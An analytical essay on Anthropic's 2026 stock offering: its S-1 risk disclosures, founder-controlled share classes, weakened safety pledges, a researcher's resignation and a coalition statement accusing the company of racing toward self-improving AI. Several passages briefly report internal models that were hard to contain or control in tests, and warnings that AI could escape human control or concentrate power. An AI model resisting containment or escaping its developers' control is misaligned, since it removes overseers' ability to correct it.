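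In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argued that the company said little about the risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. An S-1 is meant to tell investors how they might lose money, so omitting other harms is not evidence of concealment. The Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) partly serve the purpose of the prospectus Chakravorti proposed, although the company chooses what goes into them.

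### Safety as a reason to buy, and as a cost

Amodei has long argued that caution helps sales. He told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". A bank wants a model that follows instructions and does not leak its data, and some safety research also makes models more dependable. The overlap is limited, since a model that is reliable for a bank can still help its maker build a dangerous successor.

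The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Later, the filing also presents safety as an expense when it discusses Anthropic's policy of keeping customers' data for a period to investigate misuse of Fable. Mowshowitz lists this policy among the reasons for a weak third quarter. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth for Anthropic.

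Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute brought it new subscribers and praise in February. In the filing, however, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. This supports the view that the refusal involved real risk, although by October Anthropic also had a legal reason to describe the risk as fully as possible.

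Before the offering, Anthropic's messages to customers became more commercial. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted two launches around the start of September. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic advertised that its new models would interfere with medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity. This is consistent with a company softening its safety message when it began to hurt sales. A more accurate filter would also produce these figures without letting more dangerous requests through, because the safeguards on Fable had blocked many harmless ones.

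### Which commitments bind the company

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Courts will normally accept any informed and rational decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, so a board could satisfy the duty whether it released a risky model or held it back. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted attack could not sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

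The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power because it can elect and remove a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The founders control most other votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock, of which only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in profits |
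|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

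Someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes, so public shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic put profit first. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described one advantage of this, which is that it could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns. The drawback is that a handful of people will make decisions about Claude that affect everyone who uses it. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that this group excludes Mann, although Anthropic calls him a co-founder.

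The structure protects the mission only as long as the people in control want to protect it. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. These people know the most about the technology, and many joined because they feared it, but they also own ordinary shares and would lose a great deal of money if the company slowed down. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to gain control once enough founders have left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

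Investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic must keep growing quickly or raise more money. Investors who cannot outvote the founders or dismiss Amodei under the share structure can still refuse to lend to the company.

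The RSP binds the company least, because Anthropic can amend it, as it did in February when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Going public may make secret violations riskier, since shareholders could sue if Anthropic falsely told them it was following the policy. They would have a much weaker case if it openly changed the policy first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Amodei had told the public much the same in September.

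### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, while Anthropic was preparing its prospectus, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the company. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives.

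Coxon also wrote that such warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he resigned two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested, and he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon gave up shares in a company about to be worth more than $1 trillion when he resigned. He may have gained fame, but few people would give up that much money just for attention, so his resignation is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. He was also in a position to know what his colleagues believed, and several of them publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low. *Why did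 this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Coxon gave up a fortune to repeat the fears of Anthropic's staff, which is hard to explain if they invented those fears. But he was not defending the company. If its people sincerely believe that their work could kill everyone, they need a stronger justification for continuing it than if they were exaggerating. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers carried on.

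More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mainly to timing, because Americans had since turned against data centres. He also noted that a popular claim gains believers because people see it everywhere, whether or not it is true.

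Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It repeated that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. Darren Jones, a British politician, said that people's explanations ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" before a share sale, and that governments should step in either way. He proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

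Four days after the resignation, the leaders of the other big labs endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Coxon's post may have made them more willing to do this, but lab employees had been asking for the means to slow down since July.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. Anthropic's Amodei had signed the same organisation's 2023 statement about extinction. The new statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

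The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the founders of PauseAI want development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

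The range of signatories makes it unlikely that one faction's grudge produced the statement, but they may have signed it for opposite reasons. Someone who wants a pause may think Anthropic ignores its own warnings, while someone who wants faster progress may think the warnings are a pretext for controlling competitors. Some signatories also have commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The charges therefore need checking against the record.

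The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) opens with the charge that Anthropic "races to build" self-improving AI despite warning that it could escape human control and concentrate power. The group objected to the gap between this effort and the company's public image. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the group also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

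Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 largely supports this. He described self-improvement as the core of the business plan and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic usually tells the public that it stays at the frontier because leaving it to less careful labs would be dangerous. It also told investors that it would lose business if it fell behind. Both reasons can be true, but the commercial one would give Anthropic a reason to stay at the frontier even if all its rivals were careful.

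"Races" is still too simple a description. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated recent incidents. Amodei later disclosed a training delay and proposed legal speed limits. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too.

The signatories also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". There is plenty of evidence for this, including its San Francisco billboards and Daniela Amodei's speech at the Nasdaq on the morning of the listing. Anthropic hardly denies it, since it says openly that it wants companies to compete on safety. The practice is objectionable only if the branding isn't backed by real safety. The accusation is weakest for investors, because Anthropic seems to have toned down its mission in the S-1 to reassure them.

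The third accusation is that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It did weaken them, but calling the February revision quiet is unfair, because Anthropic announced it and one of its authors defended it at length. "Quietly" better describes how Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025.

The claim that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" is partly right. Anthropic's draft federal bill favoured developers, but the company had also supported state laws and opposed a ban on them.

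The verdict that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" depends on the standard. Outside experts have graded it slightly above its competitors, so it may be the safest of them. It fails if the standard is whether it can control what it is trying to build. Hubinger comes close to saying so in a remark reported by Lichtenberg, that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. No other lab has shown that it has one either.

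The last charge is a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which gives the charge some support, and Anthropic itself told investors that AI could concentrate power in harmful ways. But the same votes would let the founders turn down a profitable but dangerous project over shareholders' objections. Their control could serve a dangerous ambition or be a useful safeguard, depending on how they use it, and the offering documents can't show which it will be.

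### The split with the safety movement

The statement made public a dispute that had been growing for months. Nolan reported in late November that researchers and policy experts who had been among Anthropic's closest allies now saw it as a threat. Steven Adler said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

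Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Former staff and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its original culture.

Adler's view is compatible with the grades that put Anthropic ahead of its rivals. If the greatest danger comes from whichever lab first automates its own research, a careful leader could be more dangerous than a careless company far behind. Anthropic's defenders reply that some lab will lead, so it had better be a careful one. A spokesperson gave Nolan Anthropic's usual argument for a race to the top and said the company remained "true to our vision".

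That defence is strongest if outsiders can check how careful Anthropic is. City AM cited a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), however, includes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

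On 24 November, five days after the listing, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies held models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

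These worries came from employees and became public through a news report at a bad time for a newly listed company, so they are less likely to be marketing, though a cynic could still compare them to the Mythos announcement. Anthropic's reply also removed the reassurance that withholding a model usually gives, because a model that helps build its successor can do harm without being released to customers. If the problem lasts, Anthropic will have to explain to shareholders why it is not selling its best product.

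### What the investors' response shows

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day but fell below the offering price within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic's safety cannot have worsened and improved that much in two weeks, so most of the price movement must have had other causes.

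Investors bought shares despite the warnings of extinction, but that does not show they disbelieved the warnings. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and that otherwise an Anthropic share will be worth $100 and a bond $80. The expected values are then $90 for the share and $72 for the bond. The share is worth 25% more than the bond with or without the risk, because extinction would make both worthless. Believing the warning therefore does not weaken the investor's financial reason to choose the share over the bond.

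A smaller disaster, such as an accident that led to lawsuits or another government shutdown, would hurt Anthropic's shares but not the bond. Investors evidently thought that the expected profits outweighed those risks. Some may have trusted the company's safeguards, while others may have cared only about its growth. The MisAnthropic Statement appeared too late to test these motives, since most buyers would already have placed their orders.
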